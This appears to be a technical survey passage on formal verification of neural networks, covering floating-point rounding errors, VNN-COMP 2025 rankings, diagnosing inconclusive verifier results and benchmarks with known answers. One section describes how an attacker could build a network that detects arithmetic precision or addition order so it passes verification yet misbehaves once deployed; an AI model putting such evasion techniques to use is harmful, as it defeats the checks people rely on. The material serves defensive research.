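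Shorter formats make the problem worse. Some accelerators use BFloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 4 and 8, its numbers are about 0.03 apart, so scores of 4.10 and 4.09 both round to 4.09375.

An ONNX file doesn't determine which program the verifier should analyse because, as Manino and colleagues point out, the format leaves out implementation details that affect rounding. Even a single machine may not always add numbers in the same order. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural network computations run by someone else, lists several causes, including changes in how the hardware schedules its work and the merging of several operations into one. Some libraries force identical results, but they slow the network down.

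The number types in VNN-LIB 2.0 at least let users specify which arithmetic they mean. Tools that analyse program code directly can in principle verify the program itself, but so far they can't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

### Tools that answer anyway

Jia and Rinard showed what can happen when a verifier ignores rounding. They trained small convolutional classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and verified them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses Gurobi. To get a margin close to zero, they took an image that MIPVerify had proved robust and darkened it until reducing its brightness by another ten-millionth would have made the proof fail. They then used MIPVerify to find the allowed image with the lowest margin and made random changes to its pixels of at most 2 × 10^-7, keeping those that lowered the margin further. Changes this small barely affect the exact margin, but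 they change the rounding errors.

The experiment used 32 images from each dataset and five implementations of convolution, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. In 82 of the 320 cases, the search found an allowed image that changed the program's answer, although MIPVerify had ruled this out. In 18 of those 82, MIPVerify's lowest-margin image was enough without random changes. One GPU implementation accounted for 32 of the 82. It uses the Winograd algorithm, which computes convolutions faster but with larger rounding errors.

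On the same MNIST images, CROWN proved 29 of the 32 originals robust and none of the darkened versions, whereas MIPVerify reported all 64 as robust. CROWN's relaxation was loose enough that its bounds went negative well before the margin shrank to the size of the rounding error.

A loose relaxation does not guarantee a correct proof, however. Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN returned a false proof, and they found counterexamples on all five implementations. The network's scores differed by only about 10^-7, but Jia and Rinard note that an attacker could add layers that multiply the scores by ten million and limit them to the range from −2 to 2. The final scores would then look normal, so a large margin at the output does not prove that rounding is harmless.

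Later work has turned this weakness into a more general attack. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that even verifiers described as sound bound only the real-valued function, so they don't guarantee how a deployed network behaves. Slides from the car-parts company Continental (2026) describe how an attacker can build a network that detects the precision of the arithmetic it runs on. The expression 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit, so an attacker can use it to make the network behave well during verification and badly after deployment.

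Another detector responds to the order of addition. In 64-bit arithmetic, (2^53 + 1) + 1 gives 2^53, but (1 + 1) + 2^53 gives 2^53 + 2. A verifier that adds in the second order and rounds its bounds outwards gets a range containing only 2^53 + 2, which excludes 2^53. Careful rounding makes a proof sound for one order of operations, but the deployed program may use another. Continental reports that the group has developed an algorithm that handles different orders and plans to publish it.

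Researchers have also started to build certifiers for networks as they run in floating-point arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) accounts for rounding in both the network's execution and the certifier's calculations. Its method uses Lipschitz constants, which bound how much a network's output can change for a given change in its input.

### Two rankings for one competition

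When the organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 checked counterexamples, they found that some inputs violated the property on one machine and not on another, as Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*. Kaulen and colleagues write that the organisers hadn't seen this in earlier competitions. The organisers published two sets of results, one counting only counterexamples that violated the specification when they reran them, and the other also accepting those that fell short of violating it by up to 10^-6.

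The rule matters for proofs as well. If two tools disagree and the counterexample is valid, the organisers count the other tool's proof as incorrect and apply the 150-point penalty. These are the results for the main track:

| Tool | Score, zero tolerance | Score, 10^-6 | Incorrect, zero tolerance | Incorrect, 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
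| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place, and the other positions stayed the same. The CIFAR-100 benchmark alone caused the swap. NNV had the best result there with zero tolerance, with 190 proofs, but 19 of those became errors when the tolerance was applied, and its score for the benchmark fell from 100 to 0.

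The number of incorrect results across all tools rose from 62 to 495, but most of the increase doesn't come from rounding errors in the tools. SobolBox, whose proofs are estimates from samples, accounts for 382 of the 433 additional errors, all on a benchmark of text classifiers called safeNLP. NNV used a method with only probabilistic guarantees for some networks, which may explain why it reported almost twice as many proofs on CIFAR-100 as α,β-CROWN. The additional errors of NeuralSAT and CORA were all on SoundnessBench, where every instance has a counterexample by design, so any proof is wrong. The strict rule didn't count these proofs as incorrect because the counterexamples to them narrowly failed the organisers' check.

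With zero tolerance, verifiers also earned points for contradictory results. α,β-CROWN earned points for counterexamples on all 50 SoundnessBench instances, and NeuralSAT earned points for proving 12 of the same instances.

PyRAT's two errors are more likely to be real rounding disputes, since its developers say its bounds are sound under floating-point arithmetic. Both were on MetaRoom, a benchmark that tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same under camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

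### What settles a borderline instance

Splitting removes relaxation error, but the verifier still computes each piece's bound with the same arithmetic. The cat example has no ReLUs to split. If the verifier halves the ranges of a and b instead, one piece always contains the corner where both are 2^-24, and that piece's lower bound stays at 0 however long the search runs.

A longer search can help if the counterexample is borderline but the true minimum margin is clearly below zero. Many attacks stop as soon as the margin reaches zero, even if a slightly different input would push it to −0.1. A few more steps may produce a counterexample that works on every machine, and Kaulen and colleagues suggest research into such counterexamples. If the true minimum is close to zero, a longer search can't find a clearer violation.

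Higher precision reduces the rounding error itself. A 64-bit number keeps 53 binary digits, which makes rounding errors about 500 million times smaller than with 32-bit numbers. In the cat example, 64-bit arithmetic gives the exact margin at the critical corner in either order, so the tool can prove the property. α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, and Gurobi users can tighten its tolerance to 10^-9.

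The resulting proof applies to the real-valued function, but the 32-bit program that adds from left to right still produces a tie. For the proof to cover the program too, the lower bound must exceed the largest rounding error the program can make. Jia and Rinard recommend that tools report which implementations their proofs cover, because switching to the Winograd algorithm or a shorter number format can invalidate a limit on the error.

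The user can also move the specification away from the boundary. In the cat example, a tool can easily prove that the margin stays above −0.001. It can also refute the claim that the margin stays above 0.001, using a counterexample that misses that bound by almost 0.001, which is enough for replay to confirm it. Together, the verdicts show that the smallest margin is within 0.001 of zero. They don't answer the original question, but they show why the tool couldn't. Jia and Rinard warn against using such a buffer as a safety guarantee, for example by verifying changes of up to 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, because nobody knows whether the buffer is large enough without a proven limit on the error.

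Computing with exact fractions would remove rounding error from the verifier, but it would be slow, and the proof would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard propose changing the network instead, by restricting its activations and weights to multiples of fixed step sizes. If both are multiples of 1/64, every exact sum of products is a multiple of 1/4,096, or about 0.00024. As long as the error in the computed sum stays below half of that, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum, and every machine gets the same answer.

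## Finding the cause in the tool's output

A verifier can return the same "unknown" verdict because of a loose bound, an unfinished search, an unsupported layer, or a margin too small for its numerical precision. To identify the cause, a user has to read the rest of the log and often rerun the tool with one setting changed.

### What the tools print

α,β-CROWN has separate messages for an undecided run and a timeout. Le Gall (2023), in *Add support for the prover alpha-beta-CROWN*, gave the CAISAR platform four patterns to look for in the tool's output: "Result: safe", "Result: unsafe", "Result: unknown" and "Time out!!!!!!!!". No pattern covers exhausted memory or an unsupported layer, so after those failures the user has to look for an error message. The patterns date from April 2023, and a script that searches for exact strings like these can break whenever developers reword them.

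In an older edition of the documentation for Marabou's Python interface, the function that solves a query returns an empty dictionary for "unsat" and a dictionary of variable values for "sat", along with statistics about the run. The documentation lists no value for an undecided run, so a script that only checks whether the dictionary is empty could record a timeout as a proof. In March 2024, a user reported in Marabou's *Issues* that some queries ended in "error" instead of "sat" or "unsat". A February 2024 report describes an out-of-range error on an ONNX network with a convolutional layer, which suggests where to look for the cause.

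NNV's safety checker has three statuses: safe, unsafe and uncertain. CAISAR replaces the output of PyRAT and nnenum with its own labels, such as "Valid", "Invalid", "Unknown" and "Timeout", which can hide a failure. *Artifact for CAV submission 169* (2025), the software package for the paper on CAISAR, includes ACAS Xu properties in two forms, one with normalised inputs and one with the normalisation built into the network. For two properties, nnenum proved one form, but the result for the other was "Unknown" because, according to the package's instructions, nnenum had crashed.

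| Tool | Labels for an inconclusive run | Other failures |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | "Result: unknown", "Time out!!!!!!!!" | No pattern in CAISAR's driver |
| Marabou | None in the older Python documentation | Users report a bare "error" |
| NNV | "Uncertain" | No separate status |
| PyRAT and nnenum, through CAISAR | "Unknown", "Timeout" | nnenum crashes appeared as "Unknown" |

### Different causes under one label

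VNN-COMP gives a timeout, a runtime error and an "unknown" the same zero points, so a team's score doesn't show which was common. The detailed result files are more useful, but the same entry can still have different causes. In VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results* for one ACAS Xu instance, nnenum proved the property in 6.4 seconds, four other tools also proved it, and six timed out. DNNF, one of the six, only searches for counterexamples, so it could not have proved the property with any time limit. Marabou, another of the six, is complete on such networks and would have finished eventually.

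Researchers often merge labels when they summarise experiments. Troxell and colleagues count timeouts together with "unknown" and errors together with unsupported networks. Their table therefore separates failed proofs from failed runs, but it doesn't show how many failed proofs timed out.

Wrappers, which are programs that run a verifier and collect its results, can lose even more information. CTRAIN's *abCROWN* documents the source code of a wrapper for α,β-CROWN, which is part of a package for training and verifying networks. If α,β-CROWN raises an exception, such as for an unsupported operator or a graphics card that is out of memory, the wrapper prints the error trace and returns "unknown" with a fixed maximum loss in place of the running time. If α,β-CROWN itself returns "unknown", the wrapper reports a timeout and by default records ten times the time limit, even if the run stopped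 early. With the default limit of 600 seconds, it records a run that stops with "unknown" after 5 seconds as 6,000 seconds.

A second function in the package runs α,β-CROWN in a separate process and stops it at 1.2 times the limit, again returning "unknown". It never checks the exit code (the number a program returns to the operating system when it stops), so it prints "Function finished successfully." even if the process crashed. The penalties are reasonable for someone tuning a verifier's settings, since every undecided instance counts against the settings. But the user can't find the cause from the recorded times and needs to keep the printed log as well.

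### Asking for a reason

In SMT-LIB, the input language of general-purpose logic solvers, the user can request ":reason-unknown" to find out why a result was "unknown". The standard defines two replies, "memout" for exhausted memory and "incomplete" for a kind of problem that the solver is known to be unable to always decide. A solver may also give a more specific reason. cvc5's *Solvers & Results* describes a Python function that returns the reason for the last "unknown" as text.

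Asking a tool why it returned "unknown" helps only if developers have supplied a reason. CAISAR's *How to add a solver* explains that each tool's driver translates the tool's printed output into the platform's internal form. The driver format has a place for a reason after "unknown", but Le Gall's driver for α,β-CROWN leaves it empty. In one of CAISAR's tests, a cvc5 run ends with the line "Goal G: Unknown (unknown)".

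Other verification software distinguishes more of the causes. The results of SV-COMP (2017), a competition for verifiers of ordinary programs, list "unknown", "out of memory", "timeout" and "error" separately. The neural network verifier ny returns exit code 0 for a proof, 1 for a violation, 2 for "unknown" and 3 for a timeout. These codes have no common meaning across tools. A Python program that crashes with an uncaught exception also returns 1, so a script written for ny's codes could record another tool's crash as a violation.

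### Specifications with several alternatives

A label may also combine several results. In the competition's format, a specification lists alternative ways the property could fail. For the cat photograph with ten classes, it lists nine, one for each wrong class. The allowed inputs can also consist of several boxes, which adds more combinations.

The tool should return "sat" if any alternative is feasible, because one counterexample is enough. It should return "unsat" only if every alternative is infeasible. If it finds no feasible alternative but leaves at least one undecided, the result is "unknown".

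Suppose a tool proves that the photograph can't be classified as a ship, a truck or any other wrong class except dog, which it leaves undecided. It prints "unknown" for the whole specification, even though it has ruled out eight of the nine wrong classes. Running the tool on a separate specification for each wrong class shows which one is responsible. This also helps when a tool checks the classes in order and spends the whole time limit on the first, because the others may be easy to decide.

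Troxell and colleagues found a bug in a popular open-source verifier that broke the rule for combining results. Their paper withholds the tool's name because of anonymous review. The bug was in a preliminary step that uses mixed-integer programming. This step went through the alternatives and appeared to return the status of the last one it checked. The table compares that behaviour with the correct rule for three alternatives:

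| First | Second | Third | Correct result | Status of the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsat | unsat | unsat | unsat | unsat |
| unsat | sat | unsat | sat | unsat |
| unsat | unknown | unsat | unknown | unsat |
| unsat | sat | unknown | sat | unknown |

The team observed false "unsat" verdicts, which could occur only when a feasible alternative came earlier in the list and an infeasible one came last. They noticed the bug because they had built the instances to guarantee a counterexample. The last row shows that the same bug could also make the tool return "unknown" after it had found a feasible alternative. The developers approved a fix that makes the tool return "sat" at the first feasible alternative and "unsat" only after ruling out all of them.

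### A diagnostic procedure

The following checks start with those that take the least effort. Each sign has more than one possible cause, so it helps to go through the whole list before settling on one.

1. Read the exit code and the error trace. A trace that ends in the code for loading the network or converting an operator points to an unsupported file. It can also come from a damaged file or from the choice of parser, since Marabou's C++ and Python parsers disagreed on a network with max pooling, according to a report from February 2024. A failed memory allocation points to memory. In a Linux shell, exit code 137 means that something killed the process. The operating system does this when memory runs out, but a wrapper may do the same to enforce a time limit.

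2. Compare the elapsed time with the limit. A run that stops at the limit was still working, although the time alone doesn't show whether the search was large or each step was slow. A run that stops early without an error probably had nothing left to try, either because it computes only one bound or because it can't split the layer responsible. It may also have reached some other cap. An example program by MathWorks, for instance, allows 150 rounds of input splitting by default. A run that goes well past its limit may have been stuck in a step that the tool couldn't interrupt, such as a call to an external solver. Start-up time also affects the comparison. nnenum's 6.4 seconds in the 2021 results were 7.37 seconds before the organisers subtracted overhead.

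3. Check whether splitting began. If the time ran out before the first split, computing the initial bounds took too long. The network may be too large for the method, or the tool may be running on slow hardware. Le Gall's configuration, for example, runs α,β-CROWN on the CPU. A missing message can also be the result of a setting. The ACAS Xu settings in MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* turn off the separate bounding pass that would otherwise come before the search. Conversely, a timeout message doesn't always mean that the run is over. In Marabou's parallel mode, a piece times out after five seconds by default, and Marabou then divides it into four.

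4. Read the first lower bound and follow how it changes. The true minimum lies between this bound and the lowest margin that the counterexample search found. If the two numbers are −0.8 and 0.3, either the relaxation is loose or the search missed a worse input. If they are −0.0000003 and 0.0000002, rounding is the more likely obstacle. During splitting, the number to watch is the worst bound among the open subproblems. If it rises, the splits are helping. If it stays flat, the splits may not affect the layer that causes the error. A depth-first search can produce the same flat line, because it may leave the subproblem with the worst bound until the end. It is also important to check the sign convention first. MathWorks' network has its outputs multiplied by −1, so the example replaces a maximum in the original settings with a minimum.

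5. Read the number of open subproblems. The list shrinks only while the verifier proves more than half of the new subproblems. Steady growth points to loose bounds or poor choices of what to split. Growth early in a run is normal, however, and a short list doesn't mean that the search is nearly finished, because a depth-first search keeps its list short throughout.

6. Check peak memory, both in the computer and on the GPU. If memory rises with the number of open subproblems, the list is using it up. If it peaks before the first split, the bounds themselves need too much. The relevant limit may be lower than the machine's capacity. The sample command for CAISAR's experiments caps memory at 8 GB. A high reading on the GPU can also be misleading, since PyTorch, the library behind α,β-CROWN, keeps freed memory in reserve.

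7. Replay any candidate counterexample in the software that will run the network. The replay should use only the recorded input and compute the outputs again. Kaulen and colleagues did this in the 2025 competition because some tools' files had missing outputs or outputs that differed from ONNX Runtime's. If the replay shows a clear violation, the property is false, whatever the label. A margin within about a millionth of zero points to rounding. A clearly positive margin usually means that the candidate came from the relaxation and not from the real network, but the input may also be on the wrong scale. ACAS Xu networks come with different normalisations, and in the one MathWorks uses for the competition's networks, a distance of 60,000 becomes about 0.667.

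Most of these checks are impossible if there is no error trace and the tool doesn't report bounds or open subproblems. A more detailed log may help, and some tools have a setting for this, such as Marabou in its Python interface.

### Reruns that change one thing

A user can test the suspected cause by rerunning the verifier with only one setting changed. If they switch to a tighter bound and a smaller batch at once and the run succeeds, either change could be the reason. Repeating the original run first also helps, because some searches are randomized and their running times vary.

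| Change | Result that supports the diagnosis | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller input region | The bound becomes positive, as expected with a loose relaxation | The smaller region leaves out a real counterexample |
| Tighter bound method | The first bound rises or the tree shrinks, so the relaxation was loose | The ranges of hidden neurons changed as well |
| Smaller batch | The memory error disappears, so the batch was too large | Another program has freed memory on the same GPU |
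| 64-bit numbers | A bound or margin near zero changes sign, so rounding mattered | The new run followed a different search path |
| Longer limit | The tool reaches a verdict, so the search needed more time | A random choice led to a counterexample sooner |

Running the verifier on a smaller region shows how quickly the bound improves, although a proof for that region doesn't cover the original one. If halving every input range raises the bound from −0.8 to −0.1 while the lowest margin found stays at 0.3, most of the original shortfall came from the relaxation. If the lowest margin found also rises sharply, the smaller region has excluded inputs that were close to a violation, and the comparison is less useful.

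MathWorks lists the α,β-CROWN settings for several of these tests. For ACAS Xu, it lists CROWN as the bound method, α-CROWN as a stronger method during input splitting, and a batch size of 1,000. A user could make α-CROWN the main method to test for a loose relaxation, or reduce the batch size to 100 to test for a memory problem. A tighter method can turn an early "unknown" into a timeout because each bound takes longer to compute. The timeout doesn't rule out a loose relaxation if the first bound has risen.

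The 64-bit test has a similar complication, because 64-bit numbers take twice as much memory and many graphics cards process them much more slowly. The 64-bit run may therefore time out even if the 32-bit run had a rounding problem. Comparing the first bounds from the two runs avoids this difficulty, because both runs normally last long enough to compute them.

If the log shows that the tool ran on a CPU, rerunning it on a GPU is another useful test. If the first bound is the same but the search gets much further in the same time, the slower hardware was a major cause of the unknown verdict.

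### A worked log

The log below is made up. It shows an imaginary verifier running on the earlier example of cancelling ReLU pairs, with 40 pairs and a margin of 0.05 everywhere. The verifier splits level by level, recomputes ranges after each split and bounds 100,000 subproblems per second. It has a time limit of 300 seconds and runs on a machine with 32 GB of memory.

| Time | Log entry | Interpretation |
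|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | Loaded 40 inputs, 80 ReLUs, 1 output condition | The tool can read both files |
| 0.9 s | 1,000 attacks, lowest margin 0.05 | There is no candidate to replay, and the true minimum is at most 0.05 |
| 1.0 s | First lower bound −19.95, 80 unstable ReLUs | The shortfall is far too large for rounding |
| 1.0 s | Splitting started | The initial bounds took little time |
| 22.0 s | 1,048,576 open, worst bound −9.95, 0.7 GB | The bound has improved, but the list is long |
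| 84.9 s | 4,194,304 open, worst bound −8.95, 2.7 GB | The list is four times as long, and the bound is only 1 higher |
| 168.8 s | 8,388,608 open, worst bound −8.45, 5.4 GB | The list has doubled again |
| 300.0 s | Time limit reached, 14,950,001 open, worst bound −8.45, 9.6 GB | The run stopped during the next level, with memory to spare |

The final label is "timeout", but the rest of the log points to a loose relaxation as the cause. The number of open subproblems doubles at every level, which means the verifier has not proved any of them. Each doubling raises the worst bound by 0.5, and the bound needs 17 more doublings to become positive. At the same speed, the whole search would take about 255 days.

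The label depends on the time limit. Each open subproblem takes 640 bytes because it stores two 4-byte bounds for each of 80 ReLUs, so the list of open subproblems would fill the machine's 32 GB of memory after about 17 minutes. With a one-hour limit, the same run would end in a memory error.

Doubling the limit to 600 seconds lets the verifier finish one more level, and the worst bound rises from −8.45 to −7.95. Switching to 64-bit numbers leaves the first bound at −19.95, which rules out rounding as the cause. A smaller batch wouldn't help, because the verifier didn't run out of memory.

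Shrinking every input range to [−0.002, 0.002] gives a first bound of 0.01, so the verifier proves the property there without splitting. The lowest margin found is still 0.05, so shrinking the region didn't remove a near-violation. On the original region, adding the equal-output constraints from the earlier example raises the first bound to 0.05, which confirms that the relaxation was the cause.

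## Tests on instances whose answer is known

On most benchmarks, nobody knows what an undecided run should have returned. Troxell and colleagues built networks whose robustness they could establish before running any verifier. In May 2026 they published their generator, VeriStress-GT, with results for 225 instances. The correct verdict for all of them is "unsat", so "sat" is an error and any result other than "sat" or "unsat" is a missed proof.

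### Networks that are robust by design

The two-neuron example from the earlier sections is a small case of a construction called paired biases. An earlier layer computes a number s, and the network adds two different biases to it, b and a smaller c. It then takes the difference

ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c),

which, as in that example, is never negative. The score of the correct class is a positive constant Γ plus the average of many such differences, and every other class scores 0. The margin is therefore at least Γ for every input, whatever the earlier layers compute. Bounding the two ReLUs separately loses this guarantee, for the reasons given in the section on loose approximations. The generator can add pairs, enlarge the image or shrink Γ to make the instance harder, and the one-line proof still holds.

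Another construction uses mutually exclusive activation patterns. For a central input x₀, a direction w and a positive number γ, each pair of neurons receives

z₁ = γ + w·(x − x₀) and z₂ = γ − w·(x − x₀).

The pre-activations of the two ReLUs in each pair always add up to 2γ, so the larger one is at least γ. If the allowed region is wide enough, either can be negative, which makes both ReLUs unstable, but they can't both be inactive at the same input. A pair's score is the larger of its two ReLU outputs. The correct class's output is the lowest pair score and the other classes' outputs are 0, so the margin is at least γ.

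Taking the lowest score loosens the bound further. Suppose there are two pairs, each depending on its own input in [−1, 1], with γ = 0.1. Their scores are p = |x₁| + 0.1 and q = |x₂| + 0.1, and a ReLU network computes the smaller one as p − ReLU(p − q). Even if a verifier bounded p and q perfectly, the triangle relaxation would let this last ReLU output 0.5 where p = q = 0.1. The lower bound would be −0.4, although the true minimum is 0.1.

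The exact-radius construction starts from a plain ReLU network and uses mixed-integer programming to find the radius, which is the size of the smallest input change that makes another class tie with the correct one. The specification then allows changes up to a fraction of that radius, from 50% to more than 99.9%, so the property holds. If the fraction is above 100%, the property is certainly violated, and instances of this kind exposed the bug in combining alternatives described in the previous section. Mixed-integer solvers have numerical tolerances, so the labels of instances closest to the radius are less certain than labels proved on paper.

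### What five verifiers returned

Each verifier had 600 seconds per instance on a server with 32 processor cores.

| Verifier | Proved | False "sat" | Timeout or "unknown" | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false "sat" verdicts to numerical tolerances. Several tools returned a false "sat" when the allowed change was 99.9% of the exact radius.

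In total, 352 of the 1,125 runs were inconclusive, and 186 of those, or 53%, were errors or unsupported networks. That share depends heavily on the choice of instances, because the suite deliberately includes 35 attention networks and 22 polynomial networks. The number of proofs for each construction shows how much this matters:

| Construction | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
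|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep contractive | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Paired biases | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| Input corners | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| Mutually exclusive activations | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Constant on the box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Softmax attention | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear attention | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
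| Polynomial | 22 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the 168 instances that don't involve attention or polynomial networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each proved 142 and PyRAT proved 143, so α,β-CROWN's large overall lead over PyRAT comes entirely from network types that PyRAT couldn't handle. Marabou solved none of the 57 attention and polynomial instances, and its error count is also 57.

A verifier can also reject a network that has no unusual layers. nnenum solved none of the 41 instances in three constructions that a ReLU network can express, and the paper marks their computation graphs as unsupported.

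Some of the published counts are also inconsistent. nnenum's proofs add up to 105 in the breakdown by construction but 102 in the overall results. PyRAT's 40 errors seem to include all 22 polynomial instances, which another part of the paper lists as timeouts. Counting those as timeouts lowers the total number of errors across verifiers to 164, or 47% of the inconclusive runs, so the data only support an estimate of "about half".

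α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT can use a GPU, but these runs used only CPU cores. On faster hardware, the two verifiers might have completed proofs for some of the instances that timed out.

α,β-CROWN failed on 14% of VeriStress-GT instances, but timeouts can be much rarer in less extreme use. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), it had 45 seconds per query for its search and timed out on about 1% of instances for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1.6% for traffic signs and 5% for an aircraft-taxiing network.

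### Five measures of difficulty

A known answer shows that a verifier failed but not why. Troxell and colleagues therefore computed five numbers for each instance, which they call its Difficulty Profile. None requires access to the verifier. Most use a sample of allowed inputs x₁, …, x_N and the gradient g of the margin, which gives the margin's rate of change along each input coordinate. In the formulas below, L is the lower bound from interval arithmetic and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

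| Measure | Formula | Two-neuron example | 40 cancelling pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sampled margin | M = min m(xᵢ) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Interval gap | G = (M − L)/(\|M\| + η) | 18 | 800 |
| Unstable fraction | U = unstable neurons / all nonlinear neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Local linear behaviours | A = log(number of distinct rounded gradients) | 0.69 | 0 |
| Effective gradient dimension | D = average of (\|g₁\| + \|g₂\| + …)²/(g₁² + g₂² + … + η) | about 0.1 | 0 |

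For smooth activations, a neuron counts as unstable if its slope varies by more than a set threshold over its input range. The method counts local behaviours by dividing each gradient by the largest gradient size in the region and rounding the result to a grid. The last measure estimates how many inputs the margin depends on at once. It is 1 for a gradient of (3, 0, 0) and 3 for (1, 1, 1).

The last two columns apply the formulas to examples from earlier sections, using evenly spread samples. One well-chosen split proves the two-neuron example, but the example with 40 cancelling pairs needs about a trillion leaves. Yet only the interval gap is higher for the pairs, and the last two measures are lower. A low value on one measure therefore doesn't guarantee that an instance is easy.

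The team also profiled two older benchmarks, including MNIST_fc, which has 90 instances with fully connected digit classifiers. Its last 16 instances all have an interval gap of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the others. The team suggests that loose interval bounds are the main obstacle there. But the gap formula divides by the smallest sampled margin, so a tiny margin can also produce a huge gap. For example, a margin of 0.0001 and an interval bound of −20 give a gap of 200,000. The tiny margin would suggest a rounding problem, while the interval bound of −20 would suggest a loose bound, so it helps to check both numbers before choosing a remedy.

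The other benchmark, oval21, uses convolutional networks. Seven consecutive instances have an effective gradient dimension above 1,000, more than twice the highest value in MNIST_fc, and at most two of the five verifiers proved each of them. Part of the difference comes from image size, because the measure can't exceed the number of inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an MNIST instance, unlike a CIFAR-10 instance, can't reach 1,000.

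Across all the benchmarks, the unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate when the effective gradient dimension was small.

These findings are correlations. Troxell and colleagues tried 22 other measures and dropped many because they predicted running times or timeouts poorly. The five that remain may therefore fit these benchmarks better than they would fit new ones. The team ran few repeated seeds and doesn't claim that the profile is the only way to predict running time. Sampling can also miss a narrow dip in the margin, which would make M too high.

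Changing one property while holding the others fixed gives better evidence of a cause. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* describes ReluSplitter, a tool that makes stable neurons unstable without changing the function the network computes. The modified instances were significantly harder for current verifiers, even though the correct answer stayed the same.

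The input-corners construction comes close to isolating the interval gap. It gives the correct class a constant score and each rival a convex one, so the margin is always smallest at a corner of the input box, where the generator can calculate it. These instances have A = 0 and D near 0, but the verifiers slowed down or timed out as the interval gap grew. Rounding may also have contributed, because the slopes go up to a million. With input changes of up to 0.2, a neuron's input can reach 200,000, where neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.016 apart.

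### A sharp limit on polynomial networks

To build a polynomial instance, the generator finds a point where the two classes tie and places the central input 0.02 away. The specification allows changes of up to 0.02 − δ, so the known tie lies δ outside the box of allowed inputs. The boundary between the classes may still enter the box elsewhere, so the team searched for another tie from 50 random starting points and discarded the instance if they found one. The labels of these 22 instances are therefore unproven, because the search could have missed a tie.

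In a separate test on 100 polynomial instances, the team changed one setting at a time and ran α,β-CROWN with a limit of 300 seconds. It proved 89 and timed out on 11. Increasing the number of inputs from 50 to 300 or the number of hidden neurons from 50 to 500 caused no timeouts. The degree of the polynomial and the buffer made the difference:

| Setting changed | Proved out of five |
|---|---|
| Degree 2 to 16 | 5 at every degree tested |
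| Degree 18 | 4 |
| Degree 20 | 3 |
| Degree 22 | 2 |
| Buffer 0.005 | 5 |
| Buffer 0.001 | 4 |
| Buffer 0.0001 | 1 |

For every setting, the successful runs averaged 6 to 10 seconds, and the rest hit the time limit. These averages imply that no proof took more than 46 seconds, so a one-minute limit would have given the same counts. The results don't include the bounds or the number of subproblems, which would show what the verifier was doing in the remaining time.

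The main suite has 22 polynomial instances, with a time limit of 360 seconds. At a buffer of 0.005, α,β-CROWN proved every instance of even degree, up to 22, but timed out on all four of odd degree. This may be because an even power is convex, whereas an odd power bends in opposite directions on either side of zero and is harder to bound with straight lines. NeuralSAT timed out on the instance of degree 2, the lowest degree in the suite, although α,β-CROWN proved it in about 8 seconds.

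### When the right answer is "violated"

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* from instances known to have counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else, and kept the 206 counterexamples that strong attacks couldn't find. On two of the networks, the average counterexample was less than 0.001 from an input that the network classified correctly, while the specification allowed changes of 0.2 or 0.5.

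The verifiers had 100 seconds per instance and found few of these counterexamples. PyRAT couldn't process the transformer networks, and it returned no verdict on any of the 186 remaining instances.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT returned false proofs on some networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. Both use a library that assumed that the windows never overlap or leave gaps. It didn't check this assumption, so an unsupported layer produced a wrong "unsat" where an error message would have been safer. The developers have since fixed it.

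### The same question asked of C programs

NeuroCodeBench 2.0 tests software verifiers, which are designed for ordinary code, on problems with known answers. Manino and colleagues wrote neural network components and whole networks as 912 C programs. They ran eight verifiers that analyse the programs' actual 32-bit arithmetic, and gave each run 900 seconds of processor time, 15 GB of memory and four cores.

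The property holds for 450 of the benchmark's programs and fails for 462. For functions with a single 32-bit input, the team could find the answer by trying every value. Other programs are correct or incorrect by construction, such as networks that encode a logical formula known to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable. The benchmark also includes 331 programs converted from VNN-COMP. The team replayed the counterexamples for those that violate their property, but 125 "safe" labels come from verifiers that reason about real numbers, so these labels are less certain for the C code.

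| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | Timeout | Out of memory | "Unknown" | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 340 |
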